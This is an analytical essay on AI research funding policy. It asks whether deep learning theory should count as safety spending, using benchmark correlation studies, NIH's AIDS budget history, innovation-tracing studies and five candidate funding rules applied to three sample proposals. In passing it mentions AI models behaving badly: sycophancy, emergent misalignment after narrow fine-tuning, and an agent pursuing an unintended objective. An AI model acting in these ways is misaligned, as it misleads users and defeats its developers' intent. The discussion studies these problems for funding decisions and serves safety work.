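The study used the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. It combined each model's results into one capability score, and these scores captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. It then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative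 number means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
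| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability tests was 0.68. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor way to predict which benchmarks these would be. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

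However, the correlations can depend heavily on which score is used and how many models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for accuracy on the safe records alone. With only the first nine models, the correlation for the safe records had been 0.85, which would have suggested that accuracy on them mostly measured knowledge.

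A correlation of rankings also doesn't measure the size of the improvement. If each model scored a tenth of a point higher on a safety test than the next less capable one, the correlation would be perfect, but a company could gain almost nothing by exploiting it.

Ren and colleagues compared finished models and didn't follow what happened when somebody funded a project, so their correlations don't measure the share of safety spending that helps capabilities. Researchers might teach one model to stop repeating misconceptions without improving anything else, and the correlation across models would still be high. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) mistakenly treats the correlations roughly as that share in its model of a tax that pays for alignment research. With TruthfulQA's correlation, 81 percent of the money in the model would end up helping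 capabilities.

### Does the test work for theory?

A theorem has no benchmark score, so nobody can apply the test to it directly. Ren and colleagues left out several areas of safety research, including work on making models transparent, because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks, as most learning theory does.

Researchers can test a method that comes out of theory by training the same model with and without it and measuring what changes. CompleteP, for example, reaches the same loss with less computing power, which is a capability gain. A method for reweighting training data might instead make a model less sycophantic without changing its other scores. But there is often no method to test until years after the grant, so this comparison is better suited to reviewing old grants than to choosing new ones.

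Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on flaws that will persist or get worse as models improve, which gives theorists some help in choosing problems. In their vision tests, accuracy on unusually difficult natural photographs correlated at 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. A theorist who studies models' mistakes on photographs of cows on beaches may therefore be working on a problem that companies will reduce anyway, although large models still rely on backgrounds to some extent. Sycophancy got worse with capability in the 2024 study, and emergent misalignment was most consistent in the largest open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. For problems like these, $q$ is lower because ordinary progress doesn't solve them.

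### Will theory arrive in time?

A theory result can narrow the gap between a dangerous capability and the alignment work for it only if the result arrives before that work is finished. The Wisconsin theorists' NSF grant began about 11 months after the application deadline and lasts three years. If the main result of such a project comes at the end, it arrives about 47 months after the deadline. Suppose that, at the deadline, a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the alignment work for it will take 30. The result would come about 17 months after the alignment work was finished, too late to affect either.

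Slow theory will therefore have little effect, good or bad, on the next few generations of models, so the case for funding it rests on later ones. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues that fixes found by trial and error may stop working as AI advances, but general principles about neural networks should hold as long as AI systems are neural networks. It identifies inductive bias as the central topic. A commenter objected that AI systems may eventually design successors that work differently, and the theory would then no longer apply.

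AI may also speed up work on the theory. Michael Douglas noted in September 2026 that AI systems had moved into research-level mathematics, and they proved major open theorems that year. Learning theory has open questions that are stated just as precisely and may be much easier, such as Levine's one-dimensional version of the coin game with two neurons in the hidden layer.

A grant to a human theorist adds less if an AI system would soon have proved the same theorem anyway. If the chance of that is 90 percent, both $p$ and $q$ are 90 percent, and grant A narrows the gap by 0.3 months instead of 3. In that case, paying someone for three years to prove a well-known conjecture looks like a poor use of safety money.

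Besides proving theorems, however, theorists have to choose a simplified network that keeps the important features of real ones, and state a conjecture that would be useful if true. A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not that its assumptions describe a chatbot. Soares also expects the slow steps to be in this conceptual work, because new concepts can take a generation of researchers to develop.

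If AI makes proofs much easier to produce while inventing better training methods stays difficult, theory could advance faster than capabilities for a while. But companies may benefit first, because they have far more computing power than a mathematics department and stronger models than the public can use. They also have good commercial reasons to start with theorems that make training cheaper. A public funder could pay to run similar systems on questions that companies have less reason to pursue, such as how many unusual levels a game needs before an agent learns to go for the coin. Any capability gain from that work would probably have happened without the funding, but the safety gain might not have.

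## What has happened when funders gave basic research a practical label?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has had a separate AIDS budget for decades. A good part of that budget pays for basic biology, so its history is the longest record of how a practical label affects basic research.

### A tenth of the NIH budget

Doctors first recognized AIDS in 1981, and NIH initially paid for research on it by taking money from other projects. In 1986 Congress began to earmark AIDS money in NIH's regular budget. AIDS funding then grew by 81 to 111 percent a year for three years, according to *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991), a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health. By 1990 AIDS accounted for 9.8 percent of NIH's spending, up from less than 0.1 percent in 1982.

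AIDS funding changed what scientists did. NIH normally waits for good proposals to arrive, which was too slow for an epidemic, so it issued targeted calls, signed contracts for specific work, and funded some proposals with lower review scores than usual. Basic research fell from about 43 percent of the AIDS budget in 1983 to 31 percent in 1990, when NIH's institutes typically spent about 60 percent of their money on basic research. NIH also paid for some immunology and virology relevant to AIDS out of its ordinary budget, so at that point it labeled less basic biology as AIDS research than it could have.

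In the early 1990s, Congress and NIH informally agreed that AIDS funding should grow in step with NIH's total budget, which kept its share at 10 percent. Every NIH institute had an AIDS allocation to spend each year. Because HIV attacks the immune system, an institute short of AIDS projects could argue that much ordinary immunology counted as AIDS research. Some institutes stretched the definition of HIV research and others relaxed their standards, according to Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research*. Some scientists didn't know that AIDS money was paying for their grants, so the label can't have changed their research.

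In 1996 a panel of outside experts finished what NIH (1996) called the first comprehensive review of its AIDS research. Spencer Cox, an activist who served on the part of the panel that examined clinical trials, said in *OAR Advisory Panel Would Meld 12 Trials Networks into One* that the panel found about a quarter of the $250 million for trials went to research that had little to do with AIDS, and another quarter to studies that were poorly designed or justified. The panel also wanted NIH to double the funding for projects that scientists propose themselves, as Benowitz reported in *Observers Praise AIDS Report But Foresee Problems In Implementation*, so it wasn't objecting to basic research as such.

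Basic research was harder to classify than clinical trials. When NIH's Office of AIDS Research reviewed the whole HIV/AIDS research portfolio in 2014, its director said basic science was one of the biggest challenges because it was hard to tell what was relevant to AIDS. The director also said the institutes classified their projects inconsistently, according to COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014).

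The early AIDS years suggest that a label changes research when it comes with new money and specific calls for proposals. But once an agency must spend a fixed amount under the label each year, it can meet the target more easily by reclassifying research it already funds than by funding new work. A safety budget would create the same temptation for AI funders, who could raise their reported safety spending by more than half just by counting existing theory programs.

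### What NIH cut in 2015

By 2015 treatment had greatly reduced deaths from AIDS, and some members of Congress asked why AIDS research received far more money than research on diseases with higher death rates. In August NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced new priorities in *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (2015): prevention, better treatments, a cure and the illnesses that accompany HIV, along with basic research and training that support these. In December Collins ended AIDS research's 10 percent share of NIH's budget and said that the argument for keeping it was "not a defensible one".

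The new rules still allowed basic research on how HIV spreads, causes disease and damages the immune system, which *Update on the Office of AIDS Research* (Eisinger, 2015) listed as a high priority. But immunology of general relevance no longer qualified for AIDS money, and neither did research on other viruses outside the context of HIV. A study of risky behavior did not qualify if it only mentioned HIV as potentially relevant.

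For mixed projects, NIH charged the AIDS budget according to how much of the work was about AIDS:

| AIDS share of the project | Share paid from the AIDS budget |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0% |
| 10–25% | 25% |
| 26–50% | 50% |
| 51–75% | 75% |
| 76–100% | 100% |

Suppose a project costs $400,000 and 10 percent of it is about AIDS. The AIDS budget pays $100,000, although only $40,000 of the work concerns AIDS. At 9 percent, it pays nothing. Above 10 percent, the scale always rounds up. A scientist just below a threshold therefore has a good reason to add a little more AIDS research to the proposal.

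NIH applied the new priorities to 832 outside grants that were due for renewal. It rated 242 of them, or 29 percent, as low priority. These grants were worth $65 million, or 16 percent of the money under review. NIH put this money into a common pool, and its institutes could compete for it by proposing higher-priority AIDS projects. If NIH rated the same proportion as low priority in later reviews, it would redirect more than $400 million over several years. Its annual AIDS budget was $3 billion.

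Eisinger noted that the ratings did not measure scientific merit, so these 242 grants weren't necessarily bad science. The scientists could still apply for NIH's other money, although they might face stiffer competition. For those who succeeded, the new label changed only which NIH account the money came from.

Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS* described the reform as a move away from basic science, but the budget figures don't clearly support that. NIH's combined figure for basic research, health disparities and training rose from $650 million in 2015 to $684 million in 2016, while the AIDS total stayed the same. Basic research could still have shrunk within that category. In 2025 "fundamental research" made up $1.15 billion of the $3.29 billion AIDS budget, according to NIH's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026), but this category includes research on social causes of HIV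 and isn't comparable with the older categories.

AIDS researchers lost more from the end of the fixed share than from the stricter definition. Their budget grew by about 10 percent between 2015 and 2025, while NIH's total grew by more than half, to about $47 billion. If AIDS research had kept its 10 percent share, it would have received about $1.4 billion more in 2025. Complaints about death rates probably did more than the padding to end the fixed share, but the padding can't have made it easier to defend.

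Even with published rules, applicants found it hard to tell what qualified as AIDS research. In 1988 NIH created special deadlines for AIDS proposals to speed up their review. In 2025 fewer than 40 percent of the applications sent to those deadlines qualified (Reed, Donenberg and Lorsch, 2026, *Aligning HIV/AIDS Receipt Dates with General Standard Receipt Dates*). NIH delayed wrongly submitted applications until the next round, so most of the applicants who sent them were probably confused rather than seeking a faster review. NIH abolished the special deadlines in May 2026.

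### What a narrow label leaves out

The stricter rules soon caused trouble at NIH's National Cancer Institute. The minutes, *Office of AIDS Research Advisory Council Forty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), record that the institute's director, Norman Sharpless, explained the problem to NIH's AIDS advisers that March. The institute could use AIDS money for basic research on the virus that causes Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer long associated with AIDS, but not for similar research on the Epstein-Barr virus. Yet about six times as many Americans develop cancers linked to Epstein-Barr, and a high percentage of these cancers occur in people with HIV. Sharpless worried that the policy was steering money away from research in patients' best interest.

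A task force proposed that the AIDS office and the institutes share the cost of such research. The office and institutes would agree in advance on a percentage for each area of science, based partly on how common a condition is among people with HIV. This would spare officials from arguing over every grant, though someone would still have to decide how relevant each area is.

A narrow label can also exclude research whose use nobody has thought of yet. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 1991 that most progress against HIV had come from basic research done before anyone knew of AIDS. For example, Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered the enzyme reverse transcriptase in 1970 while studying viruses that cause tumors in animals. HIV turned out to need this enzyme to reproduce. The first AIDS drug, AZT, blocks the enzyme. Chemists had made AZT in the 1960s as a possible cancer treatment.

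These examples support funding basic virology more strongly than they support calling it AIDS research. General science and cancer budgets paid for Temin's work in 1970. No AIDS budget could have, because the disease was unknown. By the same reasoning, a narrow definition of AI safety does little harm as long as somebody else funds learning theory well, but much more if general science budgets shrink and theorists have nowhere else to apply.

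### How much practical progress starts with basic research?

Funders have tried to answer this by picking successful inventions and tracing their origins. The best-known attempts gave wildly different answers:

| Study | Starting point | How far back | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight (US Defense Department, 1960s) | 20 weapon systems | About 20 years | 0.3% of 710 key events were undirected science |
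| TRACES (for NSF, 1968) | 5 innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder | About 50 years | 70% of 341 key events were research with no practical mission |
| Comroe and Dripps (1976) | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 62% of 529 key articles were basic research |

In Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers identified 710 earlier discoveries and technical advances that had made the weapons they studied better than their predecessors. They classed 91 percent of these as technology and 9 percent as science. Only about two of the 710 came from research with no practical aim. NSF, which mainly funds basic research, responded by commissioning the TRACES study.

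The different time spans explain much of the disagreement. TRACES found that research without a practical mission was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, so a study that looks back only 20 years misses that peak. The leaders of Project Hindsight recognized this limit and wrote that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more. The choice of cases also mattered, because a new missile is mostly an improvement on an old one, while the contraceptive pill was a new kind of product. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited the agency that funded it.

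The medical scientists Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked physicians to vote on the most important advances in treating heart and lung disease. With help from specialists, they then identified the knowledge each advance required and the articles that supplied it. They counted a study as basic if it investigated how something works, even if its author was trying to solve a clinical problem. By that definition, 62 percent of the articles were basic, while 41 percent reported work that had no clinical aim when it was done. At least 21 percent were therefore both basic and clinically motivated, like Pasteur's work.

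The 62 percent figure, which funders often cited, isn't reliable. Jonathan Grant, of the research institute RAND, and his colleagues re-examined the study and found its method ambiguous, according to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003). When they traced advances in the care of newborns through the references in published papers, they put the share of basic research at between 2 and 21 percent.

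All of these studies start from successes, so they can't show how much basic research led nowhere. In 2017, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided this problem by starting from more than 365,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007 and searching for patents connected to them. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 percent produced an article that a patent later cited. Basic grants were about as likely as applied ones to produce such an article.

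In a related 2019 study with Joshua Graff Zivin, they estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.7 additional patents by companies. About half of the resulting patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so the disease label was a poor guide to where the results would be useful.

This is better evidence than the earlier studies provide, but a patent can cite an article that the inventors didn't need. The grants had also all won a competition at a health agency, where basic research mostly has a broad practical purpose. That may be less true of the theorems that NSF's mathematics division funds.

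NSF and Simons made their first joint grants for deep learning theory in 2020, so judging those grants by their effect on today's safety methods allows even less time than Project Hindsight did. Their small effect so far is only weak evidence that they will never matter, but if their benefits took decades to arrive, they would come too late for the next few generations of models.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

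NIH sometimes invites proposals on a particular topic instead of waiting for scientists' own ideas. The economist Kyle Myers studied 453 such calls from 2006 to 2009 to see how far scientists would move from their usual subjects for more money. He compared the calls' topics with the past work of scientists who might apply.

Scientists wouldn't move far from their current topics. In a draft summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The summary of the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), omits these figures but still describes the costs of switching as large.

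As a rough illustration, suppose an agency has $18 million a year for safety, about what the Alignment Project had. It could pay 95 learning theorists $190,000 each, the average under NSF's program for mathematical foundations, to continue their current work. If getting theorists to change direction costs four times as much per person, it could fund only 24. But if general science programs would have funded the 95 anyway, the agency would only be relabeling their research, while the 24 would at least be working on different questions.

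Changing topics probably costs theorists less than it costs biologists, who may need new equipment, animals and staff. A theorist may only need to learn some new mathematics. Some useful changes are very small, such as asking which solution an optimizer reaches instead of how quickly it gets there.

However, applicants consider their chance of winning. Given the Alignment Project's average grant and success rate, an applicant could expect about £35,000 on average. That is plenty to make someone rewrite the introduction to an existing proposal, though it may not be enough to make them start a new line of research.

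Targeted calls may still be worth the extra money, since Myers found that they seem to attract more productive scientists. An alignment call might similarly attract strong theorists who already wanted to work on the subject but lacked funding. The research would then still be new, even though the call hadn't changed their interests.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A wide label is more dangerous for AI safety funding than NIH's experience suggests. Medical research doesn't usually make a disease spread faster, though there are exceptions, such as experiments that make viruses more contagious. An immunology grant with little relevance to AIDS normally just costs money, but a learning theory grant with little relevance to alignment might also make the next model cheaper to train. A safety fund with a loose definition could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

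The patent studies apply poorly to deep learning theory for the same reason. When a drug company uses publicly funded research in a product, patients usually benefit, which is what NIH wants. When an AI company uses a theorem, the result may be cheaper training runs. The rules for transferring learning rates from small models to large ones would score highly in a study that counted commercial use, although they have done little for safety.

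Companies also play a much larger role in AI than in biomedicine. American industry spends perhaps two or three times as much on biomedical research as NIH does. In AI, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together put more than $300 billion into capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centers. That is more than 400 times what NSF spent on AI in fiscal 2024, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because buildings and chips aren't research.

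When NIH took the AIDS label off a grant in 2015, the scientist could seek money from the rest of NIH's budget, which was nine times as large as the AIDS part. A learning theorist whom a safety fund turns down has a much smaller public budget to draw on, but may well get an offer from an AI company. The company can pay more than any grant would, and will probably want the theorist to work on making models better or cheaper. The scientists Myers studied were mostly choosing between NIH grants, so a public funder can't use the study to estimate how much it would cost to compete with that offer.

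## What rule could a funder adopt?

A funder has to write its treatment of learning theory into its calls for proposals, its instructions to reviewers and its published accounts. Five rules cover most of the realistic choices:

1. **Separation.** Theory and safety have separate budgets, and theorists can't apply to the safety call.
2. **Blanket label.** The funder counts all learning theory as safety research.
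3. **Themed test.** Theorists can apply to the safety call if they name a safety failure and a test of what their theory predicts about it.
4. **Markers.** Officials mark each project by how far safety motivated it: as a principal aim, a significant one or not at all.
5. **Supplement.** The general science budget pays for theory, and the safety budget pays only for extra work that connects it to safety.

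### Three proposals to try them on

Suppose a funder receives three proposals, each for €500,000 over three years.

Proposal A would predict scaling exponents from statistics of the training data. Suppose a text contains many separate patterns, and the frequency of the $k$-th most common one is proportional to $k^{-1.5}$. A model that has learned the $n$ most common patterns still fails on all the others, whose total frequency is proportional to

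$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-1.5} \approx 2n^{-0.5}$$

The exponent is therefore 0.5, and the researchers can work it out without training a model. To cut its errors to a tenth, a model must learn 100 times as many patterns. If the frequencies fell like $k^{-2}$ instead, the exponent would be 1 and 10 times as many patterns would be enough. Real text is less regular than this, which is why the project needs three years.

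Proposal B would fund a theory that predicts which of several solutions a model adopts during fine-tuning. The researchers would test the theory on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training. Before any training, they would publish their predictions of which of 20 narrow datasets will cause it in a large model. Of the €500,000, the theory costs €350,000 and the fine-tuning experiments €150,000.

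Under Proposal C, researchers would prove a tighter upper bound on the gap between training error and error on new data for infinitely wide networks. For a certain task, the bound might fall from 30 percentage points to 20.

Assume that reviewers like all three, so each gets money wherever it is eligible.

| Rule | A: scaling exponents | B: fine-tuned solutions | C: tighter bound | Reported as safety |
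|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Theory budget | Theory budget | Theory budget | €0 |
| Blanket label | Counts as safety | Counts as safety | Counts as safety | €1.5 million |
| Themed test | Not admitted | Admitted | Not admitted | €500,000 |
| Markers | None | Significant | None | €500,000, marked "significant" |
| Supplement | Theory budget | Theory budget, plus €150,000 for safety | Theory budget | €150,000 |

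### Separate budgets

Under separation, the funder would tell applicants to its safety call that general theories of training are out of scope and refer them to the mathematics program. Mathematicians would judge the theory proposals, and nobody would have to compare a proof with a new monitoring tool. The funder would report theory and safety spending as two totals that don't overlap. All three proposals would go to the theory budget, so they would take no money from direct safety work.

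Proposal B is the hardest to assign to a review panel. Mathematicians and statisticians can check its derivations, but may not notice a badly designed misalignment experiment. Such design mistakes are easy to make. In the realignment experiments, for example, most of the apparent effect came from a difference in the length of the examples. A safety panel would be more likely to catch that kind of mistake, but couldn't check the theory.

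A funder could ask reviewers how confident they are about each part of a proposal. If theory panels keep approving safety experiments that none of their members feel able to judge, those panels need other reviewers. The funder should also count the proposals that each program refers to the other, because some of them will end up in neither program.

### Counting all theory as safety

The blanket label is the easiest rule to administer. The funder adds learning theory to its list of safety topics, leaves peer review unchanged and reports a larger total for safety research. Proposal C counts even though its author hasn't suggested any use for it in safety. Proposal A also counts, so a safety budget could pay for a formula that helps companies train stronger models.

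Labeling learning theory as safety research can crowd out direct safety work if the funder has a spending target. The agency from the start spends €10 million a year on safety grants and €5 million on learning theory. If legislators tell it to spend €15 million on safety, it can meet the target at once by relabeling the theory, much as NIH's institutes did with immunology. If its theory spending later grows to €7 million, it can cut direct safety work to €8 million and still comply.

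Anyone could spot this if the funder published its spending on direct safety work, such as testing, monitoring and interpretability, as a separate line, defined the same way every year. If the safety total rose while that line stayed flat, the funder would not be spending more on direct safety work.

### A test for theorists

With a themed test, theorists would answer three questions in a separate section of the proposal:

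- Which failure of an AI system does the theory concern?
- What does the theory predict about this failure that a cheaper method wouldn't?
- What experimental result would show that the prediction is wrong?

NSF did something similar in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, which required sections headed "Components," "Rationale," "Safety Plan" and "Validation." NSF returned proposals without review if any of these was missing. Its examples of unsafe behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives," which fairly describes the game agent that ran past the coin. The themed test would be easier for theorists to pass than NSF's, because they wouldn't have to show that a complete system is safe.

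Proposal B passes. It tries to predict a specific safety failure, broad misbehavior after narrow training, and can be tested against the cheaper method of fine-tuning a small model on each dataset and observing its behavior. The theory fails if it predicts the large model's behavior no better than this method does. Proposal A doesn't pass as written, because a high loss isn't a safety failure. Its researchers could try to predict the size at which models begin to recognize safety tests, but that would be a different project. Proposal C doesn't pass because its bound covers only new data from the same source as the training data and doesn't predict any particular failure.

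At least one reviewer should be a theorist, and another should be someone who runs experiments on large models. The funder would count the full cost of admitted projects as safety spending. It should publish each prediction before the experiment and the result afterward, so that later panels can see which kinds of theory have worked.

The test excludes theory whose use nobody can foresee. In 1970, Temin could not have named AIDS as a reason to study tumor viruses. The early papers on infinitely wide networks would have failed the test for the same reason as proposal C, yet they led to μP, the rules for transferring learning rates from small models to large ones. μP was a gain in capabilities, so a safety fund would have had little reason to regret rejecting this work, but the next unforeseen use could be in safety.

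To find out what it is missing, a funder could reserve a tenth of its safety budget for proposals that fail the test but that theorists rate very highly. If the safety budget were €10 million a year, the reserve would pay for two €500,000 projects annually, or ten over five years. Ten projects are too few for a precise comparison with those that passed, but if safety researchers were using the results of four or five of the ten, the test would clearly be too strict.

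### Markers borrowed from climate aid

Governments that give development aid have marked their projects by degree since about 2000. They use the Rio markers, named after the Rio conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) gives the scores:

- **2, principal:** the donor would not have funded the project but for this objective.
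- **1, significant:** the project has other main aims, but its designers shaped it partly to serve this one.
- **0, not targeted:** somebody examined the project and found that it doesn't pursue the objective in any significant way.

Officials leave a project's score blank if nobody has examined it. Doing the same for old theory grants would be useful, because people would not mistake unexamined grants for ones judged not to be safety research.

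Officials score a project on its purpose as stated in the funding documents, not on its results or any helpful side effects. For example, a project to prepare clinics for the extra disease that climate change will bring can get a climate marker, but a project to treat the same diseases in the same clinics can't if its documents don't mention climate change.

An AI funder could mark its projects in the same way without changing who may apply or how panels score proposals. After the awards, an official would read each winning proposal and decide which mark, if any, to give it. Proposal B would probably be marked "significant", because the researchers chose to study misalignment and designed the experiments around it, though they could have tested the same theory on photographs of cows. The mark would be "principal" if they were developing the theory only to explain misalignment. A project can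 have more than one principal aim, so one marked "principal" for safety could still be basic research. Proposals A and C would get no mark.

Scoring the original documents also settles what to do about Montúfar's ERC project, which mentioned safety only in its final report. It scores 0.

Applicants could try to raise their score by adding a sentence about safety. OECD guidance offers some protection against this. A "vague declaration of intent" scores 0, as does a minor extra such as greening a school's roof during a renovation. Specific activities and ways to measure their results count in a project's favor. The OECD also flags projects whose title and description show no clear link to the objective, so that donors can revise the score.

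The European Union's experience shows that such safeguards aren't enough once a funder has a target to meet. The European Commission used the markers to count 0, 40 or 100 percent of a project's cost as climate spending. The European Court of Auditors examined 24 projects from Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research program, and found that nine had a weaker link to climate than the Commission claimed. In 2018 the Commission reassessed some research topics and projects, which raised the program's reported climate contribution for 2017 by 41 percent. Science|Business reports that across the whole EU budget, the auditors rejected about €72 billion of the €216 billion that the Commission had counted as climate spending for 2014–2020, mostly in agriculture.

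Counting proposal B at 40 percent would add €200,000 to the safety total, but that doesn't match the cost of any part of the project. The OECD designed the markers to describe aims, not to produce exact sums. An AI funder should therefore publish the amount under each mark without weighting it by a percentage.

To check whether safety wording raises marks, the funder could delete the safety paragraphs from a random sample of proposals each year and have outsiders mark what remains. In a proposal like B, the experiments would still show the link to safety. If many other projects dropped from "significant" to 0, their original marks would have come from the safety wording.

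### Paying only for the extra work

With a supplement, the funder leaves the theory call and the theory panel unchanged. Researchers who win a theory grant can then apply for extra money from the safety budget to run an experiment, rent computing power or hire someone who knows how to test large models. A small safety panel judges only this request, and the funder counts only the supplement as safety spending.

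The general budget would pay €350,000 for proposal B's theory, and the safety budget would pay €150,000 for its fine-tuning. Proposal A would get its theory grant, and its researchers could also request money to check whether their method predicts anything about dangerous abilities. If the safety panel refused, they would still have the theory grant. It's hard to think of a supplement that would make sense for proposal C.

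Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, offers a partial precedent. Under its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*, it pays for biosafety training for the staff on a grant, and for dedicated people to manage a project's biological risks if the institution doesn't already provide them. This money is for making research safe rather than for research on safety, but Wellcome does treat safety as a cost that a funder can budget for separately.

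The rule is cheap. If five of the 15 projects in a round of MFAI, NSF's program for the mathematical foundations of AI, each received an extra $200,000, the total would be $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million that NSF planned to spend on each round of its safety program. Theorists would also have to change direction only slightly, which matters because Myers found that large changes are expensive.

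The main danger is a token experiment. A theorist might hire a student to fine-tune a few models, write a short report and carry on as before. The supplement is also wasted if the team would have run the experiment anyway. A funder can check for this by following the applicants it turned down. If most of them run the experiment with other money, the supplement isn't needed. The funder should also check whether theorists change their theories when the experiments contradict them.

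### Can reviewers see capability side effects coming?

None of the five rules addresses the possibility that proposal A will mainly help companies. With markers, officials ignore side effects by design. The French government does count harmful effects in its environmental budget, marking spending from 3 for the most favorable to −1 for harmful. According to the European Court of Auditors, France classed 1.7 percent of its budget as unfavorable and 0.9 percent as mixed in 2020. An AI funder could add a similar negative mark for research that advances capabilities, but it would have to judge the effects of research that nobody has done yet.

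Biologists have the most experience with such judgments, because research on how diseases spread can also show people how to make them worse. The strictest current rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They forbid federal funding of research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if it could do serious harm to society.

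Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal meets this definition. If it might, a committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and an independent federal body then reviews the proposal, ideally within 90 days. Researchers whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report it, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

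The independent body may also audit a random quarter of the "no" statements each year. If two researchers wrongly answered "no", an audit of that size would miss both about 56 percent of the time, so much of the deterrence has to come from the penalties.

There is little evidence yet on how well the policy works, and it was slow to produce. A presidential order in May 2025 set deadlines for new restrictions, but Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without a policy. The policy was released in July 2026. NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until detailed requirements were ready. By then, some research had been on hold for about a year.

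Scientists also disagree about what the policy means. ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness agency, promised "a single, clear standard" in its summary of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Much depends on what experts count as a "non-trivial likelihood" of a bad outcome, which is the policy's threshold.

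The list of outcomes is still worth copying. For learning theory, it could be short: a better scaling exponent, a reduction of more than 10 percent in training compute, or a way to overcome an obstacle to training larger models. A project to improve exponents would qualify for review, and Proposal C would not. Proposal A would probably qualify too, since anyone who can predict exponents from data may learn which data would improve them.

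Proposal B is unlikely to make training cheaper, but its risk is closer to the ones biologists worry about. A theory that predicts which innocent-looking datasets turn a model malicious would help a saboteur. Reviewers might miss this risk if their form covered only capabilities.

Reviewers can recognize an attempt to make training more efficient much more easily than a theorem that somebody else will use for that purpose years later. With this list, they could have flagged a proposal to develop CompleteP, the method for scaling networks in depth, which saved 11.8 percent of computing power. But few would have predicted μP from the first papers on infinitely wide networks.

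### What the British and European reviews add

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, tries to encourage applicants to be honest about risks. In its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, it promises that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions". Applicants must consider safer methods first. For example, virologists can often study how a virus enters cells by using a virus that can replicate only in the laboratory. In *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, UKRI announced a new question on application forms from early 2026 and said it expects researchers and reviewers to consider uses beyond the intended ones.

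A theory funder could take the same approach to proposal A. The researchers would declare that their results might help companies improve exponents, and they wouldn't lose points for saying so. The funder could then ask whether they could learn as much by predicting how a measure of risk grows with model size. Sometimes they couldn't, and when they could, the change would reduce the side effect but not remove it.

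The EU separates this kind of review from the judgment of scientific quality. In Horizon Europe, its current research program, applicants fill in a table of ethics issues that includes AI and potential misuse. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), ethics experts screen proposals during or shortly after the scientific evaluation and can add conditions to the grant. If serious problems remain after a second assessment, the EU can't fund the project. Applicants who declare a misuse risk must explain how they will prevent or reduce it, and they can lose part of the grant if they break the resulting obligations (*Guidance note — Potential misuse of research*, 2024).

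But proposal A's researchers could honestly tick "no" under misuse, because a company that uses their formula to build a better chatbot isn't misusing anything. The American and British rules wouldn't cover the proposal either. UKRI's statement applies to AI only where it overlaps with biology. The U.S. ban generally exempts purely computational research, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless foreign institutions or people of concern are involved.

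Biology research is also easier to contain than theory. A reviewer can ask for a safer laboratory or a weakened virus, and an institution can lock up a sample, but nobody can take back a published theorem. Stopping a theory project also achieves little if companies are about to find the same result.

Any list of worrying outcomes would also go out of date quickly. The US government has to revisit its biology policy at least every four years. If the computing power used for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 625-fold in that time, and a saving that once looked trivial could be worth a great deal.

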